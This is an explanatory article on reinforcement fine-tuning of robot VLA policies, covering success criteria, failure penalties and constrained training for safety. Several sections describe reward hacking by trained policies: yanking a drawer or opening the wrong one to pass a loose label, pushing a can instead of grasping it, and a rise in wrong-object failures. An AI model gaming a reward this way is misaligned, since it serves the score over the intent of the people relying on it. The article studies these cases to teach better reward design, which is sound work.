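# Reinforcement fine-tuning of robot policies: designing rewards that express human intent

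## What reinforcement fine-tuning adds to learning from demonstrations

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, the state of the robot's joints and an instruction into movements. Reinforcement fine-tuning improves a policy after it has learned a task from human demonstrations. The robot attempts the task many times, a person or another program scores the attempts, and training then makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

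A robot arm in front of a cabinet with three stacked drawers might be given the instruction "open the middle drawer". A few times a second, the policy receives the current images, the joint positions and the instruction, and outputs a short sequence of movements. Many current policies that work this way are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes a VLA as starting from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, which is then trained further to output robot actions. The robot therefore does not have to learn from scratch what "drawer" means.

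That further training usually takes the form of imitation learning. A person steers the arm through the task by remote control, say fifty times, while a computer records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce the difference between its predicted movements and the person's. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning this way, using the usual name for imitation learning on a pretrained VLA. An older name is behaviour cloning. The training objective does not measure whether the drawer opens, so a policy that follows the recorded path closely but misses the handle by a centimetre may match the recordings almost as well as one that grips it.

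### Where copying falls short of intent

A skilled demonstrator reaching for a handle rarely misses, so the recordings hold few examples of an arm that has drifted to the left of it. Once a small error puts the robot there, its next movement is close to a guess, which leads somewhere even less familiar, and the errors compound. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this to the robot's inability to recover from a mistake, and derives a loss that grows with the square of the task's length. For example, suppose the policy has a 1 percent chance of slipping at each of 40 steps. It would spend an average of 0.4 steps off course if it always recovered at once, but about 7 if it never recovered. Doubling the task to 80 steps would raise the average without recovery to about 25.

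Robots may fare worse than this, because their movements are continuous quantities rather than choices from a list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps out disturbances on its own and the expert acts smoothly and consistently. This worst case applies when the learned policy is also smooth and deterministic. Many VLAs avoid it at least in part, because they output several movements at a time and draw them from a probability distribution. Both practices reduced the error in the paper's simulations. The paper also proved that demonstrations covering a wide range of situations help.

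The main proof covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including reinforcement learning on a fixed set of them. A reward alone therefore doesn't fix compounding errors. Fixing them requires data from the situations in which this particular policy goes wrong, collected either by letting the robot practise or by having an expert step in and correct it.

*SAIL* (2025) notes that imitation limits a policy to the speed of its demonstrations, and presents a system that ran up to 3.2 times faster on real robots. Training only on the fastest demonstrations helps surprisingly little. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) tested this with DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. The fastest episodes had 1.5 times the pace of the whole collection, but a policy trained only on them ran just 1.07 times faster than one trained on everything.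 Both papers offer remedies that don't use reinforcement learning, so slowness alone is a fairly weak argument for it.

Mistakes in demonstrations are harder to remove. If the demonstrator fumbles the handle in one recording out of five, the policy learns to reproduce the fumbling too. *SpeedTuning* (2026) attributes such mistakes partly to the remote-control equipment, which can be so unintuitive that even competent people operate it clumsily.

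Demonstrations also don't show which of their features mattered. Suppose the top drawer happened to be slightly open in every recording. A policy could learn to reach for the middle drawer or for whatever is just below an open one, and no recording would distinguish the two. *CIVIL* (2025) describes the same problem with a robot that locates a cup by looking at a bowl. It grasps the cup correctly in every training example because the two are always in the same relative position. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed in simulated control and driving tasks that giving the policy more information can make the problem worse. Practice would expose the drawer mistake only if somebody closed the top drawer for some of the attempts.

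### Putting a number on an attempt

A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. A reward is the number given to a step or to a whole rollout, and training tries to raise it. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a VLA using a reward simple enough for almost any task: −1 for every step along the way, 0 at the end of a successful rollout, and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. In the drawer example, that last number is −100.

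The return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout. If the robot opens the drawer after 40 steps, the return is −40. If it runs out of time after 40 steps with the drawer still shut, the return is −140.

The value of a situation is the average return the policy gets from that point on. If a policy opens the drawer in 7 attempts out of 10, the value at the start is −70, which is 0.7 × (−40) plus 0.3 × (−140). Halfway through, with the gripper in front of the handle and 20 steps to go, the same success rate gives a value of −50.

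The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average from the same situation. Suppose that half the time the fingers close squarely on the handle, after which the drawer opens in 98 cases out of 100. With 19 steps left, the value of that new situation is −21. Adding the −1 for the step just taken gives −22, compared with the average of −50, so the square grip has an advantage of +28. The other half of the time the fingers catch only the edge, the chance of success drops to 42 percent, the new value is −77, and the advantage is −28. The advantage identifies the grip as the step that mattered, which the return can't do because it combines all 40 steps. These values aren't known beforehand, so a second model has to estimate them from past rollouts, and the accuracy of the advantages depends on those estimates.

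The reference policy is the policy before fine-tuning, which in this example grips squarely 50 percent of the time. A KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Training might push the rate of square grips towards 100 percent without a penalty, but only to 60 percent with a heavy one.

### One cycle of fine-tuning

The cycle begins with the robot running the imitation-trained policy, perhaps 300 times. The policy's movements vary a little between runs, so the robot grips squarely in some and poorly in others.

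Amin and colleagues then had human raters judge each rollout on several points of quality, and combined the judgements into a yes-or-no success label for the whole rollout. The label determines the rewards, the second model learns to predict values from them, and every recorded movement receives an estimated advantage.

One of several training algorithms updates the policy to make movements with a positive advantage more likely. If the robot uses the square grip in 60 percent of attempts instead of 50, the drawer opens in about 76 attempts out of 100, up from 70. The robot then repeats the process with the new policy, because the new policy will make mistakes that the old rollouts may not contain.

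Each part of the cycle helps with a weakness of copying demonstrations. The rollouts include situations the demonstrator never encountered. The reward of −1 per step favours a faster robot than the one in the recordings, and fumbles now lower the total reward. The demonstrator's skill therefore need not limit the robot's.

The size of the gain depends on the task. On folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 rollouts with no human corrections raised the number of successful folds per hour by 50 percent. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round used 600 unaided rollouts and another 360 in which experts could step in. Output per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. A narrower test used a T-shirt laid out in a way that often led the existing policy to fold it wrongly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. Two rounds of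 600 rollouts brought success to 97 percent with no new demonstrations, though people still had to label the rollouts and reset the scene between attempts.

Other teams have needed much less robot time. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 successes out of 30 on every task evaluated, including striking a pool ball into a pocket, after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice data. The result is impressive, though thirty straight successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which reinforcement fine-tuning generalized substantially better to unfamiliar situations than supervised fine-tuning, but training took significantly more resources.

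Evidence also suggests that some tasks don't need their own cycle. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one general policy that matched specialists tuned by reinforcement learning on jobs such as operating an espresso machine, with no extra training for each job. This does not show that robots can do without scores, because the training data included rollouts from policies that reinforcement learning had already improved, and annotators had graded episodes from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes in them. Human judgement of the rollouts entered training through these labels, which let the engineers ask for quality 5 and no mistakes in the policy's prompt.

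### Intent, reward and behaviour

Every success rate above depends on how someone defined success, so it helps to distinguish what people want, what the reward function scores highly, and what the trained robot does.

The intent is what the people concerned want from the robot, including conditions they never stated. Someone who asks the robot to open the middle drawer presumably also wants it to leave the top drawer alone and keep the middle drawer's contents inside. The reward as written is the rule, rater or model that assigns a rollout a number. The behaviour is what the policy does after training.

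Suppose a rater quickly checks a photograph of the cabinet taken at the end of each rollout and marks a success whenever a drawer is open. With the same rewards of −1 per step and −100 for failure, four rollouts might give the following results.

| Rollout | Steps | Success label | Return | Fits the intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer gently | 40 | Yes | −40 | Yes |
| Yanks the middle drawer and spills its contents | 25 | Yes | −25 | No |
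| Opens the top drawer, which is easier to reach | 30 | Yes | −30 | No |
| Never gets a grip | 40 | No | −140 | No |

The gentle opening is the only outcome anyone wanted, but it earns only the third-highest reward. A policy that mostly fails will at first improve under this reward, because it distinguishes a drawer that opened from a cabinet that stayed shut. But the better training works, the more the policy will favour the yank and the top drawer.

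Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the behaviour the reward favours and the behaviour people intended. This fault is in the reward itself, so it exists before the robot moves. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward while serving the intent less well. It doesn't require cunning. If the robot yanks the drawer once by accident and the rollout gets a higher score, such as −25, the update makes yanking a little more likely.

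A misspecified reward does not always lead to hacking. If the reference policy never yanks and never strays to the top drawer, the faulty label may do no harm for many rounds, which is one reason to keep a new policy close to the old one. This protection can weaken as methods improve, because more capable agents exploit misspecified rewards more effectively (Pan and colleagues, 2022, cited in *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A bad outcome also does not always mean the reward is wrong. The robot that never gets a grip correctly earns −140, and the problem is that training has not yet worked. More practice is a sensible response in that case, but the wrong one if the robot is already hacking.

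Real progress can also mask reward hacking. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a policy to open a middle drawer, using a learned model of success as the reward. The policy opened the correct drawer more often, but wrong-object failures, in which the policy performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name, also became more common.

### Where the method came from, and who uses it

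Robots learned from rewards long before VLAs existed. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the field from hand-written rules through deep learning to the wide adoption of imitation and reinforcement learning, and then to the addition of large language and vision-language models. In 2018, the QT-Opt system applied reinforcement learning to camera-guided manipulation on a large scale. Getting started was difficult because a robot that begins with random movements may never open the drawer, and a success label then gives it nothing to learn from. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) names two obstacles to reinforcement learning on VLAs, the number of attempts it needs and the difficulty of designing effective rewards. Starting from an imitation-trained policy reduces the number of attempts but doesn't make the rewards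 easier to design.

The other source of reinforcement fine-tuning is language model training. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained a policy using a reward learned from people's preferences. Developers later used the same approach to make language models more helpful, commonly with a KL penalty to keep the new model close to the old one. Later language models improved at step-by-step reasoning through rewards for the final outcome alone, and *SimpleVLA-RL* applies that idea to robot actions.

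By 2026 there was plenty of research. In *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026*, Reuss (2025) counted 164 submissions on vision-language-action (VLA) models to the machine-learning conference ICLR, up from 9 in 2025 and 1 in 2024. He described reinforcement fine-tuning as the main hope for raising real-world success from 70–80 percent to 99 percent, with no standard method yet. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat reinforcement-based methods as a separate class in *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models*, a survey of more than 300 studies. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) devote an entire survey to these methods, *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning of Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, and researchers scheduled an RL4VLA workshop on the subject for July 2026.

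Reinforcement fine-tuning was still uncommon in the leading models. In November 2026, Kadam and Parsa described supervised fine-tuning as the default way to adapt a VLA. Of the 22 main models they compared, they listed reinforcement learning as the step after pretraining for only two: the Physical Intelligence model that folded the T-shirts and a navigation model called VLingNav. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the comparison includes only what developers published and what the survey counted as a distinctive choice.

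## State what counts as success

A person would understand the instruction "open the middle drawer", but someone labelling 300 videos of a robot trying it needs details such as how far the drawer must come out, how long the robot may take, and whether a rollout still passes if a spoon lands on the floor. If nobody settles these questions in advance, each labeller will answer them differently, and the robot will learn from inconsistent labels.

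A usable criterion might be that, within 30 seconds, the middle drawer is open by at least 15 centimetres, the other two drawers are shut, and everything that was in the middle drawer is still there. A labeller can check each part against the video if the camera can see into the drawer. The criterion leaves out the word "gently" because people disagree about what looks gentle, and instead rules out the damage that rough handling would do, which here means spilling the contents. A yank that spills nothing still passes, so whoever wrote the criterion has to decide whether that is acceptable.

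### Criteria for laundry, boxes and coffee

Amin and colleagues needed criteria for jobs that take minutes and can go wrong in many ways. They settled on these:

| Task | What the robot must achieve | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Take one item from a basket, fold it and stack it in the top right corner of the table | 200 seconds |
| Mixed laundry | Fold the item correctly and place it on a stack | 500 seconds |
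| Cardboard box | Turn a flat sheet into a box, label it and stack it in a crate | 600 seconds |
| Double espresso | Complete every step from grinding to serving, with no critical mistake such as spilling coffee or dropping the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the grounds) | 200 seconds |

Only the espresso criterion explicitly rules out events during the task. The others describe an end state and a deadline. The espresso criterion needs this restriction because a robot could drop the portafilter, pick it up again and still serve a decent coffee.

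The labeller still has to judge what counts as "correctly". The annotators' criteria included the quality and placement of a fold, whether a box was damaged, and whether its stack was stable. Combining these into one yes-or-no label makes them easy to use in training but discards much of the detail. A neat fold that misses the corner of the table may get the same label as a shirt that never left the basket. A perfect fold and a barely acceptable one both pass, and if the reward also favours speed, training will push the robot towards the quickest fold that a labeller still accepts. Setting the pass mark at the quality people want every time is therefore safer than setting it at the worst they would tolerate.

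The deadline also affects what "failure" means. Most failures in box assembly were timeouts. A sound box finished after 601 seconds counts as a failure, as does a crushed one, although the factory could presumably use the sound one.

Success criteria are often looser than the instructions they accompany. *Proxy Policy Steering* (2026) lists both for twelve robot tasks. For the instruction "draw a tissue from the tissue box and wipe the pot", the criterion is that the tissue touches the inside of the pot in a wiping motion, so the pot can stay dirty. For a task to open a lidded box and take out the shoes, the criterion only requires the shoes to end up outside, so tipping them onto the floor would arguably pass. A loose criterion probably does little harm when it only measures a policy that copies demonstrations, since nobody demonstrated tipping. It would be riskier as a reward over hundreds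 of practice attempts.

Success criteria with exact numbers can still leave out part of the instruction. In RoboEval's *Lift Pot*, a benchmark task for two-armed robots, the instruction is to grasp a pot by both handles and lift it without tilting. The success criteria require the pot to rise at least 10 centimetres, stay within 20 degrees of vertical and avoid the cabinets. The 20-degree limit is a good translation of "without tilting", and a computer can check it. But the criteria don't require the robot to use the handles, so a robot that lifted the pot by its rim could pass. If the same criteria are used both to train a robot and to judge it, the omission will never show up in the success rate.

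### How much delay a failure is worth

The label records whether a rollout succeeded, but not how bad it is to fail. In the drawer example, the reward of −1 per step accounts for this by adding a penalty of 100 at the end of each failed rollout. Amin and colleagues call this penalty C_fail and made it large enough that failed rollouts have low returns. The size of C_fail determines how the robot should trade speed against reliability.

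Suppose a fast policy takes 100 steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a careful one takes 200 steps and succeeds 95 percent of the time. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the average returns are:

- Fast policy: −100 − 0.20 × C_fail
- Careful policy: −200 − 0.05 × C_fail

The careful policy takes 100 more steps per attempt than the fast one and avoids 0.15 failures. The two are equal when C_fail is 100 divided by 0.15, or about 667. The fast policy is better below that value and the careful one above it.

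| C_fail | Average return, fast | Average return, careful | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −120 | −205 | Fast |
| 667 | −233 | −233 | About equal |
| 2,000 | −500 | −300 | Careful |

C_fail therefore states how many steps of delay the designer would accept to avoid one failure. Whether 667 is a lot depends on how long a step lasts. The arms in these experiments received 50 commands a second, and if each command counts as a step, 667 steps is about 13 seconds. If a person can put a failed attempt right in 5 seconds by nudging a shirt into place, a C_fail of 250 would be reasonable, and the fast policy is the better one. If each failure means five minutes of mopping up coffee, the figure is 15,000 and the careful policy wins easily. (This treats a second of the person's time as equal to a second of the robot's, which most employers would dispute.)

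The break-even point also depends on how failures end. Suppose every failed attempt runs until a limit of 400 steps instead of stopping early. The fast policy fails more often, so it reaches the limit more often, and its average length rises to 160 steps, compared with 210 for the careful policy. The gap narrows to 50 steps, and the break-even value of C_fail falls to about 333.

A very small C_fail creates a worse problem, because failing can earn a higher return than succeeding. With C_fail at 50, a robot that drops the portafilter at step 100, ending the rollout, has a return of −150, while one that serves the coffee at step 200 has a return of −200. Setting C_fail above the length of the longest permitted rollout gives every success a higher return than every failure, but it doesn't remove the tradeoff between speed and reliability. At 50 steps a second, the 200-second limit for T-shirts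 is 10,000 steps. Even with C_fail at 10,000, raising the success rate by one percentage point is worth only as much as saving 100 steps, or two seconds, on each attempt.

These sums describe a policy that exactly maximizes its average return. The training in π*0.6 is less precise because it uses only whether each action's estimated advantage exceeds a threshold. The constant still affects those estimates, so it is worth choosing deliberately.

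Other common scores also include a penalty for failure, even if it is unstated. The reward in *SimpleVLA-RL* is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for time. Under this reward, the careful policy scores 0.95 and the fast one 0.80, no matter how long the careful one takes within the step limit. Counting successes per hour reverses the order, because a failure then loses only time. The fast policy completes 0.8 tasks per 100 steps and the careful one 0.475.

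These scores count all failures equally. A late coffee and a spilled one both incur the penalty C_fail, although people would prefer the late one.

### Changing the robot by changing the label

A stricter success label can remove a specific recurring error. In a T-shirt folding test, Amin and colleagues counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. The shirt always started in a position that had often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly, yet success reached 97 percent after two rounds of 600 rollouts.

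The existing policy often failed but presumably got the collar right on some attempts. The strict label separated those attempts from the rest without anyone having to write a formula for the collar's position, and training then made the movements behind them more likely. Under a looser criterion, such as "folded and stacked", many of the bad folds might have passed, and training would have done little to correct them. A team can therefore correct a robot's habit by changing what its labellers accept. Here, this took about 1,200 labelled attempts.

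The paper attributes the result entirely to data the robot collected on its own. But an appendix also lists 658 episodes with human corrections among the data gathered for the experiment, so the corrections may have contributed to the result.

The experiment tested one fault, which was easy to see on video, on one shirt from one starting position. It is good evidence that a label can fix a specific, visible mistake. It is fairly weak evidence for anything broader, such as that the robot would keep the collar up on a crumpled shirt pulled from a basket, or that five strict conditions would work as well as one.

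Strict success criteria can also hinder training, because a label can only favour behaviour that the robot sometimes produces. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, a policy with no task demonstrations never succeeded on five simulated tasks, so every rollout earned 0 and training changed nothing. On a task that involved picking up two bottles, training raised one policy's success rate from 1.2 percent to only 4.3 percent, but raised the rate of a policy with more demonstrations from 29.7 percent to 68.3 percent.

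A designer can estimate the risk before starting. If the current policy meets a criterion once in 100 attempts, about six of 600 rollouts will succeed. If it does so once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 55 percent chance that all 600 fail. A sensible response is to demonstrate the missing behaviour first, or to begin with a looser criterion and tighten it once the robot passes regularly. Starting with a looser criterion needs some care, because the robot may learn a shortcut that the final criterion forbids.

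### When the robot finds another way

In the collar experiment, people knew which behaviour they wanted to remove, but a success label can also encourage behaviour that nobody anticipated. *SimpleVLA-RL* describes a case from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots, in which the task was to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After reinforcement fine-tuning, the policy had learned to push the can across the table instead. Similar pushing appeared in tasks that required placing one object to the left or right of another.

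The researchers call this "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut, and present it as a discovery. They compare it to a language model finding a new way of reasoning during training. They attribute this to grasping and pushing earning the same reward once the can is in place, so the policy can use either.

Equal rewards allowed pushing, but it probably spread because it succeeded more often. A grasp can slip, and pushing doesn't require the gripper to close accurately around anything. Success on the can task rose from 28.1 to 61.2 percent over training, although the paper doesn't report how many of those successes were pushes. The researchers describe pushing as more efficient, but their reward doesn't favour speed, except that the robot has to finish before the step limit.

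Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on whether pushing serves the intent less well, and the evidence about intent is mixed. Baidu's *Robotwin 2.0 快速实践*, a guide to using the simulator, reproduces a task description in which the robot has to pick up the can, move it upward and place it near the pot. Pushing the can doesn't follow that description. But the descriptions also contain programming advice, such as which functions to call and how far to shift a target position, so they read more like directions for a programmer scripting the task than like the wishes of someone who wants a can moved. The demonstrations all grasp the can, but they don't resolve the question either, because the simulator generates them with a program and the grasping reflects how somebody wrote it.

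Whether pushing the can counts as success depends on what grasping it would have achieved that pushing doesn't. A lifted can passes over anything in its path and doesn't scrape the table, and an open can is less likely to tip if it isn't shoved from the side. If the can is sealed and the table is bare, these differences don't matter, and pushing is better because it does the same job more reliably. If the can is open and full of soup, and a phone lies between it and the pot, pushing may violate wishes that the person had but the label left out.

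Pushing the can may be worse in practice than it looks in the simulator, where scratches on the table don't matter and the can slides as smoothly as the programmed friction allows. The paper's real-robot trials covered other tasks, so they don't show whether the push works outside the simulator.

A designer who dislikes the push is usually better off starting with conditions on the outcome than requiring a grasp: the can is upright, nothing has spilled, and nothing else on the table has moved. Requiring a grasp would bring back the slips that pushing avoided and rule out other good methods that nobody has thought of yet. Part of the reason for letting a robot practise is that it may find something better than the demonstration. Outcome conditions leave it more room to do so, and they still allow pushing when it is harmless.

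Requiring a particular method makes sense when the harm doesn't show on video. A labeller can't see a hairline scratch in a worktop or bacteria on a gripper that has touched raw chicken. A rule like "lift the can" or "don't touch the food" then stands in for a result the labeller can't check. Sometimes people care about the method for its own sake, such as when a robot is showing a class how to fold a shirt.

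RoboTwin's descriptions also state what the robot doesn't have to do. For the can task, Baidu's guide says that the arm doesn't have to return to its starting position. In another task, the robot has to pick up two bottles but doesn't have to put them down. These notes stop labellers from failing a rollout because the robot skipped a step nobody wanted.

### A test for the criterion

Before training, take the written criterion and list the ways to satisfy it that the user would reject. It helps to imagine a contractor who wants to be paid for the least work and will follow the wording exactly. For some of the tasks above, the list might begin like this:

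| Criterion | A pass the user would reject | Condition to add |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirt folded and in the corner | The collar is underneath | Collar centred and facing up |
| Box assembled, labelled and stacked | Spare cardboard sheets are on the floor | Unused sheets back on the pile |
| Can next to the pot | The can has pushed a phone off the table | Nothing else has moved |
| Shoes outside the box | The robot tipped them onto the floor | Shoes upright on the table |

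The spare sheets are a realistic worry. Amin and colleagues report that flattened boxes sometimes stick together, so the robot picks up several and has to put the spare ones back. This takes time, so a reward of −1 per step discourages it unless the success criterion requires it or the spare sheets get in the way.

Each new condition slows the labellers down and makes successes rarer, so conditions are worth adding only for entries that the robot could plausibly stumble into and that would be quicker or easier than the behaviour people want. Tipping out the shoes meets both criteria. Folding the shirt into a swan would satisfy some definitions of "folded", but it is harder than folding the shirt properly, so the robot is unlikely to learn it through practice.

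A designer can repeat the test after the first batch of rollouts, starting with the successes that took the fewest steps. Even one who hadn't thought to list pushing the can would notice it within a few videos.

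## Set limits and weigh competing wishes

Someone who asks a robot to open the middle drawer may want it done quickly, gently and without hitting the mug on the counter. These wishes conflict, because a faster arm has less time to steer around the mug. A designer can maximise a weighted sum of the wishes, or maximise one and set limits on the others. The penalty of −1 per step and C_fail are weights of this kind, since together they determine how many steps of delay count as much as one failure.

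### Two policies and a mug

Suppose policy A opens the drawer in 95 percent of rollouts and hits something in 12 percent, while the more cautious policy B succeeds in 85 percent and hits something in 2 percent. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of w for a collision, the average returns are:

- Policy A: 0.95 − 0.12 × w
- Policy B: 0.85 − 0.02 × w

A has the higher return when w is below 1, and B does when w is above 1. A weight of 1 makes avoiding one collision worth as much as opening one drawer. That weight may be too high if the robot only brushes against a cushion, and far too low if the mug holds hot coffee.

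The designer could instead decide that collisions in 5 percent of rollouts are acceptable, and look for the highest success rate within that limit. This rules out using A alone. B qualifies but uses less than half of the allowance. If the robot chose A at random for 30 percent of rollouts and B for the rest, it would on average collide in 5 percent of them (0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2) and succeed in 88 percent (0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 85).

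No fixed weight singles out this mixture. At w = 1, A, B and every mixture of them have the same average return of 0.83, and at any other weight one of the two pure policies has the highest return. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) works through a similar two-state example and shows that the best policy under a limit may have to act at random. He also concedes that randomising is often too hard to get people to accept, because it raises questions of accountability. Few people would accept a coffee spill because the robot had happened to draw the reckless policy. A single policy that moves at a medium speed may do as well as the mixture and is much easier to defend.

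### How training enforces a limit

A cost is a number that marks an unwanted event, such as 1 for a collision, and training keeps it separate from the reward. If J_R(π) is the average return of policy π and J_C(π) is its average total cost per rollout, the constrained problem is:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the limit, which is 0.05 in the example. The usual approach folds the limit into a single expression, called the Lagrangian:

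L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ does the same job as the weight w, except that training adjusts it. Training raises L by changing the policy, and after each round it also updates the multiplier, with a step size of α:

new λ = λ + α × (J_C(π) − d), or 0 if that is negative

While the policy exceeds the collision limit, training raises λ, the penalty for each collision. Once the policy is within the limit, training lowers λ, and task success counts for more again. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* explains this with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

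Suppose training could only switch between A and B, with λ starting at 0 and α set to 1. Training selects A at first. A's collision rate is 7 percentage points over the limit, so λ rises by 0.07 a round. After 15 rounds λ reaches 1.05 and training switches to B. B is 3 points under the limit, so λ falls by 0.03 a round until training switches back to A. In the long run, A runs in 3 rounds out of 10, which reproduces the mixture. But if a team stops training while A is running, it is left with a policy that collides in 12 percent of rollouts.

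Real policies change more gradually than this, but swings in the multiplier are a known weakness of the method. It is therefore worth measuring the final policy's collision rate instead of relying on the average over training.

An impossible limit can make its multiplier grow until training collapses. This happened when Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, required a video-game character never to touch the ground. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1.

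### SafeVLA and its five hazards

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a VLA that controls a simulated household robot on wheels. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both, in houses it had not seen in training. A computer checked every rollout for five hazards:

- **Corners:** the robot collides with something in a confined space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits an object that it saw earlier but can't see now.
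- **Fragile collections:** it disturbs items in a dense group.
- **Critical points:** it knocks an unstable object, such as a knife on the edge of a table. The simulator identifies these by giving each object a tiny push and seeing whether it moves.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something on a list of hazardous objects.

Every violation counts equally. The limit was 20 percent of the violations per rollout that an existing method, FLaRe, settled at after fine-tuning the same starting policy for task success alone. For finding objects, FLaRe settled at 11.6 violations per rollout, so the limit was about 2.3. Training ran for 15 million steps on each of the simpler tasks and 25 million on the combined one.

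The table gives the success rate and the average number of violations per rollout.

| Policy | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43%, 13.5 | 86%, 10.3 | 14%, 14.0 |
| Fine-tuned for success (FLaRe) | 82%, 12.4 | 91%, 7.1 | 61%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty for violations | 75%, 4.8 | 92%, 7.5 | 45%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 87%, 1.9 | 93%, 0.4 | 64%, 8.1 |

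Summed over the three tasks, SafeVLA had 84 percent fewer violations than FLaRe. Its success rate was about 3 percentage points higher on average, but that difference could easily be chance with around 200 test rollouts per task. The important result is that violations fell sharply without a visible drop in success.

Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalties, and none that met the limit matched SafeVLA's success rate. In principle, a fixed penalty equal to the multiplier's final value should favour much the same behaviour, so SafeVLA's advantage presumably comes from not having to guess that value and from letting it change as the policy improves.

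The hazards in the training houses also mattered. When the robot trained in simple one-room scenes without them, it averaged 5.0 violations when finding objects instead of 1.9, and its success rate fell to 65 percent. A cost can only teach a robot to avoid events that happen during practice, which is a good reason to practise in simulation, where accidents do no real damage. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains on costs that a video model predicts for the robot's planned actions.

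### Outside the training conditions

Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials in the houses, separately and together. With all three changed, success at finding objects fell from 87 to 82 percent and violations rose from 1.9 to 3.2. The paper describes the effect on safety as limited, and SafeVLA was still far safer than FLaRe under normal conditions. However, violations exceeded the training limit of 2.3 in all four tests. On the combined task, new colours alone raised them to 15.3. A policy that meets a limit in training may therefore exceed it when its surroundings look different.

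SafeVLA averaged 2.2 violations when given unfamiliar goals and instructions that no policy could carry out, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. Its policy tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop, while the others kept bumping into things.

Another test used five new kinds of violation that a language model had suggested, such as getting stuck in doorways and making objects fall. SafeVLA averaged 0.5 of these per rollout, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. However, the original five costs already caught 95 to 100 percent of the new violations, which weakens the test as evidence of generalization. The researchers also ran the pick-up policy on a physical two-armed robot and reported that it avoided obstacles, but gave no success or violation rates.

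### What an average still permits

A limit of 5 percent allows 50 collisions in 1,000 rollouts, whether they are spread over a year or all happen in one week. SafeVLA's limits are even looser because they are set relative to FLaRe, a baseline with many violations. On the combined task, FLaRe has 43.4 violations and the limit is a fifth of that, about 8.7, so a robot that causes eight violations every time it fetches something can stay within the limit.

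Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, counted a rollout as successful only if it had no violations. By this measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 59 percent of navigation rollouts and 34 percent of fetching rollouts. If their tests are comparable with the original SafeVLA tests, nearly a third of the navigation rollouts and almost half of the fetching rollouts originally counted as successful included at least one violation.

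Their alternative replaces the average with a judgement about each situation. A second model estimates the smallest safety margin the robot would have from that point on, even if it acted as safely as possible. When that margin is comfortably positive, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training aims only to return the robot to safety. Violation-free success rose to 68 percent on navigation and 49 percent on fetching, again in simulation, but the policy still averaged 5.5 violations per fetch.

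Training alone probably can't provide a guarantee, because a learned policy can still make mistakes. *VLSA* (2025) makes this argument for adding explicit constraints while the robot is running. An operator who can't accept even one collision with a child needs constraints like these, plus a physical limit on the arm's speed and force.

### Letting the user choose the weights

Limits suit wishes that stay the same. Other wishes vary with the job. For example, a user may want the robot to open a drawer more slowly when somebody is asleep next door. Retraining the robot for each request would be impractical, so in *MO-VLA*, Yang, Wu and Jing (2026) trained one policy that takes the weight given to each wish as an input.

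The reward has an efficiency part, which rewards completing the task and penalises each step, and a "safety" part, which favours smooth movements that use little energy. The policy first learns by imitation. During fine-tuning, each practice episode uses a particular pair of weights for the two parts, and the policy learns to maximise the weighted sum. A small network turns the weights into adjustments to the part of the policy that produces movements, while the large vision-language part stays frozen. When the robot is in use, a language model converts a request into an instruction and a pair of weights. For example, "open the drawer carefully" becomes "open the drawer" with weights of 0.3 on efficiency and 0.7 on safety.

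Yang and colleagues tested the policy on eight simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, including opening doors and using a hammer. It succeeded in 90 percent of attempts on average, compared with 64 percent for imitation alone and 88 percent for a version fine-tuned only for task completion. Following many different preferences therefore didn't noticeably reduce the average success rate, although the policy did worse than the single-purpose version at opening doors and closing drawers.

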